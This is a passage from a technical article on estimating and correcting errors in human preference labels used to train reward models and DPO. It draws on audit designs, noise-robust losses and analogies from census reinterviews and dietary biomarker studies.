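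Most developers collect preference labels to train a reward model, so they need the 50,000 labels anyway and only have to decide how many audits to buy. The trade-off between buying labels and buying audits also doesn't apply to estimating the noise rate itself, because an unaudited label provides almost no information about whether it is wrong.

### Hidden test questions

A developer can mix comparisons with known answers into the annotators' ordinary work instead of checking labels afterwards. Experts can settle the answers in advance, or someone can make a pair by inserting an error into a copy of a good response. The labelling software shows these pairs at random positions, in the same format as the others, and records whether each annotator chooses correctly. Including two of these pairs in every session of 50 would produce 2,000 checked labels across the dataset.

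The main advantage of test questions is their low cost, since experts settle each question once and the software can show it to many annotators. The developer also controls when the questions appear. Placing two in a row lets the developer measure autocorrelation, and placing some early and some late in a session lets the developer measure drift, without auditing whole sessions.

Reusing questions reduces the effective sample size because some questions are harder than others, so errors on the same question tend to be correlated. If 2,000 answers come from 40 questions, with 50 answers each, and errors on the same question have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The 2,000 answers then give about as much precision as 185 independent ones. Adding new questions would help much more than showing the same ones more often.

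A bigger problem is that test questions are rarely a random sample of the real work. Developers tend to choose pairs with an undisputed answer, which are easy. In the earlier example, annotators got 10% of easy pairs and 35% of hard pairs wrong, for an overall error rate of 20%. If every test question were easy, the developer would report 10%. The FDA warns of the same problem, known as spectrum bias, in studies that include healthy people and very sick patients but leave out the harder-to-diagnose cases in between.

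Annotators may also recognise the tests. An inserted error can look artificial, the topic may not fit the rest of the batch, or the same pair may come up twice. Suppose annotators spot 30% of the test questions and, by taking more care, get only 5% of those wrong, while their error rate on everything else is 20%. The measured rate would be 15.5%. The bias would be worst for annotators who normally rush but watch for tests, and those are the annotators the developer most wants to find.

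The developer can reduce both problems by drawing the test pairs at random from the real data and having experts decide the correct label for every pair, including the hard ones. They should also replace the test pairs regularly and check whether annotators spend longer on them than on similar pairs. A small random audit of ordinary labels is a more direct check. If annotators get 10% of the test pairs wrong but the auditor finds errors in 40 of 200 ordinary labels, the 95% interval for the error rate on ordinary labels is roughly 15% to 26%. Because that interval excludes 10%, the developer should not use the test pairs to estimate the noise rate.

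## Correcting estimates and reward models with audit results

If an audit finds that 20% of labels are wrong, a developer can use the result to correct a summary of the data, such as a model's win rate, or the training of a reward model. The corrected summary is accurate as long as the remaining errors cancel on average. A reward model learns from every pair, so its correction has to be accurate for each kind of pair. Both corrections require accurate reference labels, which we assume for now.

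### Filling in the missing references

A win rate needs a true answer for all 50,000 pairs, but only 1,000 have a reference. The developer can give every pair a substitute, called a pseudo-outcome:

g + (R/π)(Y − g)

Here g is a prediction of the true answer from information available without an audit, such as the recorded label. R is 1 if the auditor checked the pair and 0 otherwise, π is the pair's chance of being audited, and Y is the reference answer (1 if the first response is better, 0 if not). An unaudited pair contributes g. An audited pair contributes g plus the prediction's error, Y − g, multiplied by 1/π because the pair represents 1/π pairs in the dataset.

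In the running example π is 0.02, and g can be the label itself. If an audited pair is labelled "first preferred" but the second response was better, its corrected value is 1 + 50 × (0 − 1) = −49. These values are meaningful only as an average. The 80 mistakes in favour of the second response add 50 each to the total, and the 120 in favour of the first subtract 50 each. This changes the average by −2,000/50,000 = −0.04, so the win rate falls from 55% to 51%.

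Like the audit weights described earlier, R/π averages 1 over all the audits the developer might have drawn. The pseudo-outcome therefore averages g + (Y − g) = Y, so it is unbiased whatever g is, though a poor prediction makes the estimate less precise. For example, using the opposite of each label as the prediction gives an estimate of 49% with a margin of 5.6 points, twice the margin from using the label itself.

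Several of the earlier methods turn out to be this formula with different predictions. Setting g to zero gives the audit-only estimate, and setting it to the probability of the truth given the label gives the 50.6% found before. Prediction-powered inference sets g to the label, and its tuned form multiplies the label by a weight λ. From the formula that Chen and colleagues derive, the best λ in the running example is about 0.59:

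0.50 + 0.59 × (0.55 − 0.54) = 0.506

The first term is the share of audited pairs in which the first response is better, and the bracket compares the labels on unaudited and audited pairs. The unaudited labels have no effect when λ is 0 and get full weight when λ is 1.

If a developer trains a flexible model to produce g and uses the same references to train and correct it, the model will fit them too closely and its errors will look too small. The developer can avoid this by splitting the audited pairs into groups and predicting each group with a model trained on the others.

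### Correcting a regression coefficient

Suppose the developer wants to know whether longer responses really are better. The first response is longer in half of the pairs, and the results are:

| | First response longer | First response shorter | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels favouring the first, all pairs | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| Labels favouring the first, audited pairs | 59% | 49% | 10 |
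| First truly better, audited pairs | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Average pseudo-outcome | 51% | 51% | 0 |

The estimated gap due to length is 10 points using the labels but zero using the pseudo-outcomes, with a margin of error of about 5.6 points. Because annotators' errors depend on length, subtracting the overall average error of 4 points from both columns would not have corrected the gap, which would have stayed at 10 points.

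Design-based supervised learning uses pseudo-outcomes in this way, as the outcome in a regression. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) compares it with three common strategies for documents labelled by a language model: using only the language model's labels, using only expert labels, or training a model on the expert labels and treating its predictions as the truth. The third strategy can preserve the bias even though it uses expert labels. A model that predicted the reference from the label alone would assign 0.778 or 0.174 to each pair, and the regression would still show a 6-point gap. The pseudo-outcome removes that gap because it also compares the predictions with the references. Chew and Williams extend the approach to three tiers of labels.

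### Errors in a predictor

Sometimes the label is the predictor and not the outcome. Suppose users saw the first response in each pair, and 50% of them returned the next day when it was truly better, compared with 40% when it was worse. If the developer compares pairs by label, the 10-point gap shrinks to 6 points, because each group contains some pairs that belong in the other:

10 × (0.778 − 0.174) = 6.04

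The 0.604 is the attenuation factor. Nab, van Smeden and colleagues (2021) describe software for such corrections in *mecor*. They explain that random error in a predictor shrinks its coefficient, while random error in the outcome of a linear regression leaves the coefficient unbiased. Errors in a binary label are never random in that sense, because they are always mean-reverting.

Regression calibration replaces the error-prone predictor with its expected true value. Here the developer would replace "first preferred" with 0.778 and "second preferred" with 0.174, and run the same regression. The predictor now differs by 0.604 between the two groups instead of 1, so a 6.04-point difference in return rates gives a coefficient of 10 points. This assumes that the label doesn't help predict whether users return once the true preference is known.

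That assumption can fail when the same person supplies both variables. If an annotator rates a response's accuracy and its overall quality, a fluent style may raise both ratings, and the shared error will look like a real association. Shaw, He and Shepherd (2018) extend the method to this case in *Regression calibration to correct correlated errors in outcome and exposure*. They subtract the expected error from the recorded outcome and regress the result on the expected true value of the predictor. An audit that finds the true value of both variables is enough to estimate both expectations, even if the errors are biased or depend on the truth. A second measurement can replace the audit even if it contains errors of its own. Repeating the original measurement works if its errors are random and independent each time. A separate objective measure, such as a biomarker, works even if the original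 errors are biased, as long as its own errors are random and independent of everything else.

Their main simulations repeat the original measurement for some of 400 individuals, and the predictor's errors have the same variance as its true values. When the errors in the two variables were unrelated, the uncorrected coefficient was 51% too low. When the errors had a correlation of 0.5, it was only 26% too low, because they created a false association that offset part of the shrinkage. Correcting the coefficient with repeat measurements from 50 individuals reduced these biases to 3% and 1%. With smaller errors and the same correlation of 0.5, however, the uncorrected coefficient had a lower mean squared error than any corrected one.

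### Training on labels with a known flip rate

A reward model turns the difference in scores, d = r(A) − r(B), into the probability that A is preferred. Suppose each label then flips with probability e, whatever the pair. A label favours A if the true preference was for A and survived, or if it was for B and flipped:

P(label favours A) = (1 − e) × sigmoid(d) + e × (1 − sigmoid(d)) = (1 − 2e) × sigmoid(d) + e

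With e = 0.2, this is 0.6 × sigmoid(d) + 0.2, which always lies between 20% and 80%. A true lead of two points gives A an 88% chance of being preferred but only 73% of the labels. An ordinary reward model fitted to those labels would estimate the lead as 0.99. It would estimate a true lead of four points as 1.32, so flips compress large leads the most.

In the audit, the error rate was 16% for pairs in which the first response was better and 24% for pairs in which the second was better. If the order of the responses is random, each response is equally likely to benefit from the bias towards the first position, and the average of 20% is the right value of e.

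One correction trains the model on this noisy likelihood, using the loss −log[(1 − 2e) × sigmoid(d) + e]. Another rebuilds the loss that clean labels would have given:

[(1 − e) × loss(label) − e × loss(opposite label)] / (1 − 2e)

With e = 0.2, this is 1.33 times the loss for the recorded label minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite one. Suppose A is truly preferred and leads by two points. The ordinary loss is 0.127 for a label favouring A and 2.127 for one favouring B. The corrected losses are −0.540 and 2.794, and since 80% of labels are right, they average:

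0.8 × (−0.540) + 0.2 × 2.794 = 0.127

This equals the loss from a clean label. In general, the terms for the opposite label cancel, and the remaining factor, (1 − e)² − e², equals 1 − 2e, which cancels with the denominator.

The corrections treat individual labels very differently. The table shows how hard each label pushes the scores when A leads by two points, including label smoothing, an older method that adds e × loss(opposite label) where the unbiased loss subtracts it:

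| Loss (e = 0.2) | Correct label widens the lead by | Flipped label narrows the lead by |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Label smoothing | −0.08 | 0.68 |
| Unbiased loss | 0.45 | 1.21 |
| Noisy likelihood | 0.09 | 0.23 |

The unbiased loss enlarges a flipped label's gradient in the wrong direction and relies on the more numerous correct labels to outweigh it. The loss also has no lower bound, so a model that memorises its training pairs can keep lowering it by widening the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses without limit. The noisy likelihood instead gives less weight to labels that strongly contradict the model's current scores.

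Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied the unbiased loss to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They proved that flips at rate e multiply the number of labels needed by roughly 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 2.8 at a 20% flip rate and 25 at 40%. In their main experiment, they flipped 40% of the preferences and trained a small model to continue film reviews positively. The sentiment classifier that supplied the true preferences scored the model's reviews at 0.99 with the unbiased loss, the same as with clean labels, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for label smoothing.

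The theory assumes a known flip rate, but Ray Chowdhury and colleagues did not measure one for real preferences. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, they tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and kept 0.1, which worked best. An audit would replace this search with an estimate.

### How an error in the flip rate carries over

An audit estimate has a margin of error, and the correction can magnify it. Suppose the true flip rate is 0.2 and the true lead is two points, so that 73% of labels favour A. The noisy likelihood would recover these leads from a large number of labels:

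| Assumed flip rate | Recovered lead |
|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 0.99 |
| 0.15 | 1.56 |
| 0.175 | 1.75 |
| 0.20 | 2.00 |
| 0.225 | 2.38 |
| 0.25 | 3.10 |
| 0.30 | no limit |

The rows for 0.175 and 0.225 correspond to the ends of the interval from 1,000 random audits. Errors in this range are tolerable for a two-point lead, but an assumed rate of 0.225 would make the estimated lead infinite whenever the true lead exceeds 3.1 points. Overestimating the flip rate distorts the estimate more than underestimating it by the same amount. At an assumed rate of 0.30, A's expected share of the labels must stay below 70%, so the model keeps widening the estimated lead without ever matching the observed 73%. An audit of 20 labels, with an interval from 6% to 44%, would barely constrain the result.

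Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, reach the opposite conclusion. Their loss is the noisy likelihood in another form, and they prove that assuming too high a flip rate is harmless if the true preference for the better response is certain. Under that condition, the correct reward gap between the two responses is infinite, so a correction can't overshoot it. The proof doesn't apply when people genuinely disagree about a pair, as they often do.

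### Tests with uniform and item-dependent flips

Experiments with uniform flips give conflicting results on how much the unbiased loss helps. With 40% of labels flipped in Anthropic's data, Wang and colleagues report that a 3-billion-parameter model beat its starting version 84% of the time after training with the unbiased loss and 70% after ordinary DPO. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) reports 79.7% for the unbiased loss and 79.6% for DPO in a similar comparison with ten random seeds. The two methods were also level on a second dataset at every noise rate. The benefit seems to depend heavily on training details. It could plausibly be small, since uniform flips leave the order of the responses intact.

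Real error rates vary between pairs, so correcting with one average rate gives the wrong result for most of them. In the earlier example, annotators got 10% of easy pairs and 35% of hard pairs wrong. If the true lead is two points for both kinds of pair, correcting with e = 0.2 gives an estimated lead of 0.80 on hard pairs and an infinite one on easy pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest setting e at least as high as the worst rate for any item. When hurried annotators get 45% of hard pairs wrong, following this suggestion would make the estimated lead infinite for every pair on which more than 55% of labels agree.

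Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tested flips that depend on the item. They gave each pair a flip score based on the length of its responses, how predictable the text was to a language model and how far apart the model scored the two responses. They then reversed the labels with scores above 0.8, adjusting the scoring so that between 10% and 40% of labels flipped. Their method, FA-DPO, uses the noisy likelihood with a separate flip rate for each pair, which it estimates during training. For these tests they let it see only the length features. The table gives the accuracy on clean test pairs after 40% of the training labels had flipped:

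| Model and dataset | Ordinary DPO | Label smoothing | Unbiased loss | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 58.6% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0% | 65.7% | 64.0% | 78.9% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 62.1% | 63.2% | 63.1% | 78.5% |

The unbiased loss with a single rate was no better than ordinary DPO in three of the four cases. It did help Pythia-1B at lower noise, with 61.7% against ordinary DPO's 58.6% on UltraFeedback when 20% of labels had flipped.

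FA-DPO's large advantage comes from a test that favoured it. The flips followed a fixed rule based partly on length, so a method that models flips by length can learn to reverse them. If hurried annotators are close to guessing on hard pairs, their errors follow no such rule. On UltraFeedback without added flips, FA-DPO raised accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its win rate against the starting model was about the same as ordinary DPO's (66.9% versus 67.0%).

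FA-DPO also can't represent a common kind of bias. Its features stay the same when the two responses swap places, so its flip rate for a pair doesn't depend on which response is better. An annotator who favours length errs mostly when the shorter response is better. A developer with an audit could handle this by estimating s and f for "longer" instead of "first" and training on:

P(label favours the longer response) = (s − f) × sigmoid(d) + f

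where d is the longer response's lead. The audit could also show directly whether errors rise with length, which Xu and colleagues have to infer from the noisy labels. None of these experiments used human errors that an audit had measured.

### What changes when errors depend on one another

If each annotator sees the pairs in a different random order, a lapse of attention affects different pairs for each person. Autocorrelated errors then act much like independent ones on any given pair, and the corrected win rate is still right on average. The autocorrelation mainly widens the margin of error, because errors in the same session are not independent.

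Clustered standard errors allow for this. The developer adds up the deviations from the average within each session before squaring them:

variance of the average = sum over sessions of (total deviation in the session)² / N²

Here N is the number of pairs. Deviations from the same session are added before squaring, so two deviations of +50 contribute 100² = 10,000 if they come from the same session, but 50² + 50² = 5,000 if they come from different ones. Deviations in opposite directions within a session cancel. A stretch of random clicking therefore widens the margin of error on the noise rate but hardly affects the margin on a win rate, because those errors favour neither side.

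Ignoring the clusters can make an interval far too narrow. Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, found that standard 95% intervals from the tuned method contained the true value less than 60% of the time in an application to television news. That would happen if the real standard error were more than twice the reported one. The standard method assumes that audited and unaudited items are independent, which may be false when one cluster contains both. Their cluster-robust version allows any dependence within clusters and can restore 95% coverage.

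The method still requires independent clusters, and the developer has to know which labels belong to which cluster. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) notes that the right level of clustering can be controversial. If annotators have lasting habits, two sessions by the same person are not independent, and the developer should cluster by annotator. In the running example's random audit, with ten labels from each of 100 people and a correlation of 0.0625 between one person's errors, the margin on the noise rate grows from 2.5 to 3.1 points. The wider margin applies to conclusions about similar annotators in future. The 2.5-point margin is enough for estimating the share of errors in these 50,000 labels, because the audited labels were drawn at random.

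A shared order causes a different problem. Take the annotators who lean towards whichever position they did not choose last time. After choosing the first response, they have s = 0.7 and f = 0.1, and after choosing the second, they have s = 0.9 and f = 0.3. Suppose they all see the same pairs in the same order and layout, and an evenly matched pair follows one in which the first response obviously wins. Nearly everyone has just chosen "first", so only 40% choose it again. The average correction gives:

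(0.40 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.33

The reward model would therefore score the second response 0.69 points higher, although the two are equally good. Going from five labels for this pair to 500 reduces the random standard error from 22 points to 2 but does not reduce the 10-point shift in the labels. Clustering by annotator doesn't reveal the shift either, because all the annotators share it. Mathur and colleagues similarly found that averaging ratings from 15 workers did not remove the influence of the preceding translation.

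With separate random orders, about half of the annotators would have chosen "first" immediately before this pair and half "second". Their labels would average 50%, and the same correction would find no lead. If the developer has already collected labels in a shared order, a random audit still corrects the overall win rate, because the pseudo-outcomes include these errors. It doesn't correct the unaudited labels that the reward model learns from. To correct those, the developer can use the audited labels to estimate s and f separately after each previous choice. In the example this gives the correct value, (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.60 = 0.50, but each set of error rates is estimated from only half of the audit.

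## What happens when the reference makes errors too

The corrections described so far assume that the reference is correct for every audited label. Suppose the auditor is an experienced reviewer who picks the wrong response on 10% of pairs. When her verdict differs from the label, either one could be wrong, and even when they match, both could be wrong.

### The error rates behind a disagreement rate

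Let e be the share of labels that are wrong, r the share of the auditor's verdicts that are wrong, and b the share of pairs on which both are wrong. A preference label has only two possible values, so two wrong answers always match. The label and the verdict differ only when exactly one of them is wrong. The annotator alone is wrong on e − b of the pairs and the auditor alone on r − b, so the disagreement rate is:

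d = e + r − 2b

Suppose the audit finds that d is 30%, and the developer knows from a separate test that r is 10%. Then e = 0.20 + 2b, and the audit provides no information about b. If the two people err independently, b equals e × r, which gives e = 25%. But b could be anything from zero to 10%, so the noise rate could be anything from 20% to 40%:

| Both wrong (b) | Label noise rate (e) | Share of the auditor's errors that the annotator also made | Correlation between their errors |
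|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0% | −0.17 |
| 2.5% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 5% | 30% | 50% | 0.15 |
| 10% | 40% | 100% | 0.41 |

A developer who ignored the auditor's errors would report 30%. That is right only if the annotators also mislabeled exactly half of the pairs the auditor got wrong. The figure is too high if they shared fewer of her mistakes and too low if they shared more. A correlation of only 0.15 between the annotators' errors and the auditor's raises the estimate from 25% to 30%.

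Auditing more labels doesn't narrow the range for e. With 1,000 audited labels, the margin of error on d is 2.8 points, and auditing all 50,000 would remove it. The developer would then know that d is exactly 30%, but e could still be anywhere from 20% to 40%. The range runs from d − r to d + r, so it narrows only if the auditor makes fewer errors or the developer learns something about b. An auditor who erred on 2% of pairs would narrow it to between 28% and 32%.

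If the developer doesn't know r either, a disagreement rate of 30% still implies that e and r add up to at least 30%, so at least one of the two people errs on 15% of pairs or more. The disagreement rate doesn't put a useful upper limit on e or r, because the two people agree whenever they make the same mistake.

Assuming that the auditor's errors are independent of the annotators' is usually too optimistic, since some pairs are hard for everyone. In the earlier example, 60% of pairs were easy, and annotators got 10% of the easy pairs and 35% of the hard ones wrong. Suppose the auditor gets 2% of the easy pairs and 22% of the hard ones wrong, which is 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each kind of pair, the annotator and auditor are both wrong on 3.2% of all pairs, instead of the 2% that overall independence would imply. They disagree on 23.6% of pairs, from which the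 independence formula estimates a noise rate of 17%, although the true rate is 20%.

In this case the developer can get the right answer by applying the formula to easy and hard pairs separately, provided they know the auditor's error rate for each. Splitting by difficulty won't correct for a shared taste for longer responses, because it affects both kinds of pairs.

### Asking the same people twice

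Statistical agencies have a similar problem when they check census and labour-force answers by reinterview. A second interviewer asks some households the same questions, so the reference is another answer from the same household.

We can estimate the error rate from the second answers if we assume that both interviews are equally reliable and that their errors are independent. Then r = e and b = e², so d = 2e(1 − e). If 18% of people change their answer, the estimated error rate is 10%. But people often repeat their mistakes. Someone who doesn't think of occasional paid work as a job will probably leave it out both times. If respondents repeat half of their errors, b = e/2 and the formula becomes d = e, so the same 18% implies an error rate of 18%.

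The interviewer can also compare the two answers and ask the respondent which is right. This reconciliation can resolve differences, but like discrepant analysis it misses errors repeated in both answers. It may also discourage interviewers from recording a different answer, because each difference means more work.

Auditors who can see the original label may behave in the same way. Suppose an auditor would judge every pair correctly on her own but accepts 30% of the labels without reading the responses. If 20% of labels are wrong, she wrongly approves 6% of all labels. All of her errors are shared with the original labels, so the audit's noise estimate is 0.20 + 0.06 − 0.12 = 14%. Hiding the label from the auditor prevents this.

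### Autocorrelation in the differences

The auditor's errors also affect measurements of autocorrelation. Suppose annotators score how much better one response is than the other, and the auditor scores the same pairs. Let u(t) be the annotator's error on the pair at position t in the session, and v(t) the auditor's error on that pair. The true score cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other, leaving u(t) − v(t). The covariance between neighbouring differences is:

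cov[u(t), u(t − 1)] + cov[v(t), v(t − 1)] − cov[u(t), v(t − 1)] − cov[v(t), u(t − 1)]

The developer wants only the first term, the persistence of the annotator's errors. The second term is the persistence of the auditor's errors, and the last two, the cross terms, link one person's error on a pair to the other's error on the pair next to it. If both people work through the pairs in the same order, a tedious stretch might make both skim and overrate the more polished response several times in a row, which would make the cross terms positive.

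Suppose the first term is 0.20, the second is 0.10 and each cross term is 0.12. The differences have a covariance of 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.24 = 0.06, less than a third of the annotator's own covariance. The developer might conclude that the annotator's errors hardly persist, when the covariance is low because the auditor's errors persisted in the same places.

Showing the auditor the pairs in a new random order removes most of this problem. Two neighbouring pairs from the annotator's session will usually be far apart in the auditor's, so a lapse by the auditor rarely affects both. The second term and the cross terms no longer include the effects of fatigue or earlier pairs, and the covariance returns to 0.20. If several auditors share the work, the developer should also assign pairs to them at random. Otherwise, an auditor who scores generously will create a correlation between the neighbouring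 pairs she checked.

Showing the auditor the pairs in a new order doesn't remove the effect of difficult pairs that arrived together in the annotator's session. Suppose an annotator judged 30 coding pairs in a row, each with a neat but broken program that anyone would overrate by the same amount. The auditor makes the same errors on those pairs whenever she sees them. These errors contribute equally to all four terms and cancel, so none of the 30 consecutive errors appears in the differences. If the auditor's errors were half the size of the annotator's, the differences would contain half of each error and only a quarter of the covariance.

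Random order for the annotators avoids these runs. But the two people's errors on the same pair may still be correlated, and this affects the variance of the differences:

var(u) + var(v) − 2 cov(u, v)

The autocorrelation of the differences is the covariance between neighbouring differences divided by their variance. Suppose var(u) is 1, var(v) is 0.5, and the annotator's true autocorrelation is 0.20. If the two people's errors on the same pair have a covariance of 0.3, the autocorrelation of the differences is 0.22. If their errors are unrelated, it is 0.13. So even when random ordering gives the right covariance between neighbours, the estimated autocorrelation can still be too high or too low.

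When labels are simply right or wrong and the auditor errs at rate r, independently of everything else, the covariance between neighbouring mismatches is (1 − 2r)² times the covariance between neighbouring label errors. In the earlier example, 20% of labels were wrong and neighbouring errors had a correlation of 0.125. If the auditor errs 10% of the time, the correlation between neighbouring mismatches falls to 0.067, and detecting it would take about 1,800 adjacent pairs instead of 500.

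### When an imperfect reference is good enough

Some corrections work even if the reference is often wrong. Regression calibration, for example, needs only the average true value among people who gave the same answer. If the reference is too high for some of them and too low for others, those errors can average out.

Suppose Q is a questionnaire answer, T is the true value and F = T + v is a fallible reference with error v. The attenuation factor is the slope that predicts T from Q, or cov(T, Q)/var(Q). The developer of the correction can't observe T and uses F in its place, which gives:

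cov(F, Q)/var(Q) = cov(T, Q)/var(Q) + cov(v, Q)/var(Q)

The last term is zero if the reference's errors are unrelated to the questionnaire answer, which means unrelated both to the truth and to the questionnaire's own errors. Larger random errors in F then make the slope estimate less precise but don't bias it. A constant bias in F doesn't change the slope either, because it shifts every reference value by the same amount.

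An alloyed gold standard is a reference that is better than the usual measurement but imperfect. Spiegelman, Schneeweiss and McDermott (1997), in *Measurement Error Correction for Logistic Regression Models with an "Alloyed Gold Standard"*, proved that regression calibration with such a reference has no bias if its errors are uncorrelated with those in the usual measurement, and derived the bias when they are correlated. Bennett, Landry and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, still call a reference a gold standard if its only errors are random and unrelated to the truth, and reserve "alloyed" for references with other kinds of error.

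Shared errors make the correction too small. Suppose true values have a variance of 1 and the questionnaire adds unrelated errors with a variance of 1.5. The attenuation factor is 1/2.5 = 0.4, so a true effect of 10 appears as 4, and dividing by 0.4 restores it. If the errors in the questionnaire and the reference have a covariance of 0.5, the factor estimated from the reference is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. Dividing 4 by 0.6 gives 6.7, which is a third too low.

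Spiegelman and colleagues found mostly small error correlations in their examples, which included physical activity, vitamins A and E, and two kinds of fat. Even where the correlations were moderate, allowing for errors in the reference hardly changed the corrected relative risks. To estimate the correlations, however, they needed a third measurement and had to assume that its errors were unrelated to those in the other two.

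Two-way preference labels never quite meet the condition for this result, because their errors always depend on the truth. In the earlier example of users who returned the next day, a correct reference gave an attenuation factor of 0.604, and dividing the observed gap of 6.04 points by that factor recovered the true gap of 10. An auditor who errs on 10% of pairs at random would shrink the factor to 0.8 × 0.604 = 0.483, and the corrected gap would be 12.5 points. If her errors all fell on pairs the annotators also got wrong, spread evenly among those pairs, the factor would rise to 0.80 and the corrected gap would be 7.5 points.

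The auditor's errors can also bias the corrected win rate. Pseudo-outcomes adjust the labels so that their average matches the reference, so they estimate how often the auditor would prefer the first response. If that response is truly better in 80% of pairs and the auditor errs 10% of the time whichever response is better, the corrected win rate will be 74%. If it is truly better in half of the pairs, the auditor's errors cancel and the corrected win rate is right.

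### Diet questionnaires checked against other self-reports

Nutrition researchers used this kind of correction for years before they could test its main assumption. Most large studies of diet and disease use a food frequency questionnaire, which asks how often people eat each item on a long list. To measure its errors, researchers compared it with food diaries or 24-hour recalls, in which people report everything they ate the day before. These references are more detailed and rely less on long-term memory. But they are also self-reports, so a person who leaves out snacks on the questionnaire may leave them out of the recall too.

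For a few nutrients, researchers can use a biological measurement as the reference instead of what people say they ate. In the doubly labelled water method, people drink water containing heavy forms of hydrogen and oxygen, and researchers calculate energy use from how quickly each disappears from the body. Protein contains nitrogen, and about 81% of the nitrogen in people's food ends up in their urine, so researchers can estimate protein intake from urine collected over 24 hours.

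The Observing Protein and Energy Nutrition (OPEN) study used both methods on 484 volunteers aged 40 to 69 in Maryland between September 1999 and March 2000. As Schatzkin, Kipnis and colleagues (2003), in *A comparison of a food frequency questionnaire with a 24-hour recall*, describe, the volunteers completed the questionnaire and the recall twice, about three months apart. They took the labelled water and collected their urine twice in the two weeks after the first round. With these biomarkers as the reference, the attenuation factors were:

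| Instrument | Energy or protein, used once | Energy or protein, repeated | Protein as a share of energy, used once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 0.04 to 0.16 | 0.08 to 0.19 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| 24-hour recall | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.37 (four recalls) | 0.15 to 0.25 |

The factor multiplies the logarithm of a relative risk, so if eating more protein truly doubled the risk of a disease, a study using one questionnaire would show an increase of only 3% to 12%.

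In *Structure of dietary measurement error*, Kipnis, Subar and colleagues compared the two kinds of reference on the OPEN data. Using the recall instead of the biomarkers understated the questionnaire's attenuation by up to 60% for protein adjusted for energy intake. A researcher with only the recall would have thought the questionnaire much better than it was and corrected the estimated risks too little.

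The explanation lies in how each person misreports. Schatzkin and colleagues use a model that, leaving out small shifts between visits, can be written as:

- questionnaire = a + cT + h + random error
- recall = a′ + c′T + h′ + random error
- biomarker = T + random error

T is the logarithm of a person's true usual intake. The constants a and a′ represent under-reporting that is the same for everyone. The slopes c and c′ are below 1 if people who eat a lot under-report more, which is the mean reversion seen in earnings. The terms h and h′ are lasting personal biases. They can be correlated in the model, since someone who under-reports on the questionnaire may also under-report in the recall.

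Replacing the biomarker with the recall multiplies the questionnaire's attenuation factor by:

c′ + cov(h, h′) / [c × var(T)]

Two errors in the recall therefore have opposite effects. A slope c′ below 1 makes the questionnaire look worse than it is, while shared personal bias makes it look better. Schatzkin and colleagues found slopes well below 1 for both instruments. For energy and protein, the variance of personal bias was three to five times the variance of true intake in the questionnaire, and similar to it in the recall.

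Suppose var(T) is 1, the personal biases have variances of 4 and 1 and a correlation of 0.4, and the slopes are c = 0.5 and c′ = 0.6. The attenuation factor estimated from the recall is then 2.2 times the true factor. If the true factor is 0.10, a relative risk of 2 appears as 1.07, and correcting it with the recall's factor of 0.22 gives only 1.37. With these slopes and variances, the two errors in the recall cancel at a correlation of 0.1, and any stronger correlation makes the questionnaire look more accurate than it is.

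The recall understated median energy intake by 10% to 20%, compared with 30% to 40% for the questionnaire. Its smaller error doesn't make it a safe reference, because the correction depends on whether the same people misreport on both. Similarly, an auditor who makes half as many mistakes as the annotators could be a poor reference if the annotators also make most of the same mistakes.

Repeating the questionnaire hardly helped, because averaging removes random errors but leaves a person's lasting bias. Dividing protein by energy helped more, because someone who under-reports all food by a third still reports the right share of protein, so part of the personal bias cancels. On a logarithmic scale, this division is a subtraction. Subtraction made hourly pay less reliable than earnings, but for the questionnaire it removed enough personal bias to raise the factor from at most 0.16 to at least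 0.3.

The OPEN results depend on the assumption that the biomarkers' errors are unrelated to the errors in self-reports. This is plausible, since what people leave off a form doesn't change the nitrogen in their urine. Energy use equals energy intake only while body weight is stable, and only 25 volunteers repeated the labelled water test.

An earlier study, *Empirical evidence of correlated biases in dietary assessment*, found a similar result in 160 women in Cambridge. The model with correlated personal biases fitted the data better than the alternatives. That model implied 51% more attenuation than the standard approach, which used another dietary report as the reference. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the attenuation factor, so a study planned with the standard figure would need to be 2.3 times as large.

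Self-reports can also genuinely agree without being accurate. The Oxford WebQ is an online questionnaire about the previous day's food, and in early tests it gave similar results to an interviewer-led recall. Greenwood, Hardie and colleagues (2019), in *Validation of the Oxford WebQ Online 24-Hour Dietary Questionnaire Using Biomarkers*, considered that comparison inadequate and tested both methods against biomarkers and a measure of energy use in 160 people. The two methods performed about equally well, but the average of two WebQ reports correlated with estimated true intake at only 0.38 to 0.47, depending on the nutrient.

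### Nutrients without a biomarker

In nutrition research, unbiased biomarkers exist only for energy, protein, potassium and sodium intake. For other parts of the diet, researchers have to make an untestable assumption about errors. Keogh, White and Rodwell (2013), in *Using surrogate biomarkers to improve measurement error models in nutritional epidemiology*, explain that with one questionnaire and one food diary per person, the attenuation factor can be estimated only if the correlation between the questionnaire's errors and the diary's errors is known. Researchers usually assume this correlation is zero.

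Diet researchers can estimate more with a second questionnaire or diary, but only if they make further assumptions, such as that a person's errors in two diaries are unrelated. The OPEN study found lasting habits of misreporting, which would make those errors related. A developer who asks one auditor to judge each pair twice faces the same limit. The repeats would show how often the auditor changes her mind, but not which mistakes she makes both times.

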